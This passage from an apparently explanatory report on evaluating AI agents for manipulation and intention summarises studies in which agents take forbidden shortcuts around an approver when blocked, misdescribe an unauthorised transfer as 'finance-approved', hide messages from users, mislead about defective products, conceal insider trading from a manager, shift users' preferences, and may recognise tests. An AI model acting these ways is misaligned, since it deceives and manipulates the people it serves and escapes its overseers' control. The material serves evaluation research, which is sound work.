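Two versions permitted the shortcut and differed only in whether it helped. Agents used it in about 8% of runs when it was useful and 0.5% when it wasn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Both versions had the same rules, so respect for the rules can't explain the difference. But taking a permitted shortcut isn't misconduct, and any competent agent would skip it when it didn't help.

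In a more worrying comparison, the rules forbade the shortcut. Agents took it in 4 of 210 runs when the official procedure worked and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Describing the task as critical made no difference. These results suggest that a permission-seeking agent is most likely to go around its approver when a refusal leaves it with no other way to finish. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, giving the agent an approved way to report that it was blocked reduced shortcuts from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18.

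The two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Some agents misdescribed what they had done. One called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", though Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception. No live person took part, so the benchmark provides evidence about whether agents avoid asking for permission, but not about whether they slant the request when they do ask.

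### Whether a stated goal counts as a gain

A tester may not be able to create the incentive by adding a sentence to the prompt, such as "you are scored on approvals". Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) found evidence of this in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six environments: bargaining, debate, contributing to a common fund, sales, a hiring-style committee and sorting an email inbox. In each environment they varied how much the instructions permitted manipulation, how strong the incentive was, and how useful manipulation would be.

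In two environments, the incentive was part of the rules. The bargaining agents, for example, divided 100 tokens according to how much each claimed to value them, and some versions subtracted a penalty for overstating. In the other four environments, the prompt mostly restated a goal the agent already had. Zaman and colleagues measured how steeply manipulation changed with the incentive. The average slopes were 0.250 and 0.181 in the first two environments and between 0.010 and 0.079 in the other four.

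The researchers conclude that stating an incentive in the prompt has no real effect, but their results support this for only four of the six models. In the inbox task, the prompt told the agent that messages on a certain topic counted against its performance, and the researchers measured how often it hid such messages from the user. The average slope was 0.079. Four models had slopes of 0.042 or less, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slope of 0.203 and Grok 4 had 0.187, about as high as in the committee task. If a prompt-only test finds nothing, the tester therefore can't tell whether the assistant is honest or ignored the stated incentive. It is safer to make the task depend on the grant, as in the booked-repair example, or to train two copies of the assistant with different rewards.

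A model that manipulated often in one environment was no more likely to do so in another. Zaman and colleagues ranked six models in each of the first five environments and compared each pair of rankings. The average correlation was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and four of the ten correlations were negative. Rankings of so few models are noisy, but the result is a good reason to test a household assistant on household purchases. Akbulut and colleagues similarly found that Gemini 3 Pro's success at changing people's minds about finance did not predict its success on health, where it was least effective.

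The choice of purchases matters too, because a test that uses only good dishwashers could miss manipulation entirely. In the environments where agents could misstate facts, manipulation depended mainly on how inconvenient the facts were. Seller agents, for instance, gave more misleading answers about defective products than about good ones.

### The causal test of intention

A difference between paired requests shows that the gain matters, but not which effect on the approver the assistant intended. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues propose a test for this in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024). An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason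 to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so its destruction was a side effect.

In the earlier dishwasher example, a slanted request was worth 8.4 to the assistant and an honest one 6.8. If an honest request would get a grant in exactly the cases where the slanted one does, it would also be worth 8.4. The slant would then have no advantage, so an assistant that chose it for its higher value intended to obtain the grant.

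An action can have several reasons, none sufficient alone, so the full definition of intention uses the smallest set of outcomes that, once guaranteed, removes the action's advantage. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from the decision to the utility, which is also the condition for an instrumental control incentive. Intention differs from the incentive in that it concerns why the agent chose its action rather than what it could gain by controlling a variable.

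Testers usually can't inspect an agent's utility, so the paper also gives a behavioural test, in which they guarantee the outcome and see whether the agent acts differently. In one example, an agent was trained on a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places changed course.

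The paper also applies the test to GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and the model told the user to call for help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. This suggests that it gave its first answer to get the user medical help.

For the household assistant, the tester could say that the approver has already agreed to the dishwasher but still needs a written summary. If the assistant now mentions the noisy pump, it was probably leaving it out to get approval. But the announcement may also change the summary's apparent purpose. The tester can check this by adding a condition in which the approver has already refused. If the assistant mentions the pump in both conditions, that is stronger evidence that it had been omitting the pump to win approval.

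The test can mislead when the guarantee carries other information. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have alerted the model to what the text was, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A naive reading of the test would instead conclude that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains more generally that context easily changes a language model's beliefs, and that models often treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

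In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) ran a related experiment with two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each played a trading program that had used inside information and had to answer a manager's question about it. When the manager didn't already know about the tip, the preference for concealing it was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than when the manager did know. Whether the answer could mislead someone therefore affected the models' choice. But the effect varied with the phrasing of the question, from 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive phrasing to only 8 points and 1 point with negative phrasing. A test that uses a single wording could therefore find a large effect or almost none.

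### Comparing with an agent that could not change its users

The natural test for a preference-inferring agent is the comparison Kasirzadeh and Evans use to define exploiting user tampering. The tester trains one copy of the agent on simulated users whose preferences respond to its actions and another on users whose preferences don't, then compares the copies' behavior. In their political news simulation, a copy trained without the polarizing effect would have had no reason to keep showing right-wing articles to left-wing users, because those articles would only have lost clicks.

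Kasirzadeh and Evans count a single difference between the two policies as exploitation, but two training runs will differ somewhere by chance. The tester should therefore train several copies in each world and check whether copies from different worlds differ more than copies from the same world. The tester also has to examine the differences themselves, since they may be harmless, as in the clickbait example.

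The two copies can then help explain drift in real users. Suppose households initially choose capsules for 20% of their coffee orders, and the tester randomly assigns them to three groups. After six months, the share is 24% in households that reorder from their own list, 30% in those using the copy trained on unchangeable users, and 41% in those using the ordinary assistant. The first 4 points of the increase are natural drift. The next 6 are a side effect of suggestions from an agent that never learned to gain by changing anyone. Ordinary training added the last 11, which removing the incentive could prevent.

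This breakdown is reliable only if the simulated users respond to suggestions as real households do. Otherwise, the ordinary assistant may have learned to exploit an effect that doesn't exist in real households, or failed to learn one that does. The tester should also keep measuring people who stop using the assistant, to avoid mistaking their departure for a change in taste.

### How tests mislead

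Simulated people are cheap to test with, but they are easier to deal with than real ones. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 simulators with 451 real people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were too cooperative, seldom pushed back when the agent made a mistake, and rated the agent too favourably. On an index of similarity to human behaviour, the best simulator scored 76.0, while real people compared with one another scored 92.7. An agent has little to gain from slanting what it tells an approver who agrees too readily, so testing with one can make the agent look more honest than it is.

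Simulated users can also make a test overstate manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in Gemini's conversations with simulated participants than in those with real ones. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Checking a simulator's quality beforehand may not help. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), three sets of checks failed to detect a simulated user that favoured one agent enough to change the agents' rankings. For paired requests, a tester can avoid some of these problems by scoring only the assistant's first message, before anyone replies.

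A model may also behave better because it recognises the test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear mentions of being tested in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined the internal activity of six open models and found a signal in each that helped separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers gave no sign of awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. If an assistant recognises both halves of a pair as tests, it may write honest requests in both, and the tester will find no difference. Building the pairs from real household records should make them harder to recognise as tests.

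Scoring an agent by its tone or results can mislabel honest persuasion as manipulation. "The kitchen floor will rot if we wait" sounds like pressure, but it is useful advice if the old machine is leaking. A reviewer can tell the difference only by checking the facts. Counting how many people changed their minds doesn't separate persuasion from manipulation either. In Akbulut and colleagues' study, 30.3% of Gemini's messages on public policy contained manipulative cues when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal, but people's views changed to a similar extent in both conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change.

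Short tests miss slow changes in preference. In the earlier example of Bob, converting him benefited the agent only from the third step, so a two-step test would find nothing. A test covering only the first quarter of Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation would mostly show the recommender learning its users' politics.

A short test also needs far more people than a long one. Suppose 20% of households prefer capsules, and the assistant raises that share by a quarter of a percentage point each week. After two weeks, the difference from a group without the assistant is half a point, and detecting it would take about 101,000 households in each group. After a year, the difference is 13 points, and about 180 households per group would be enough.
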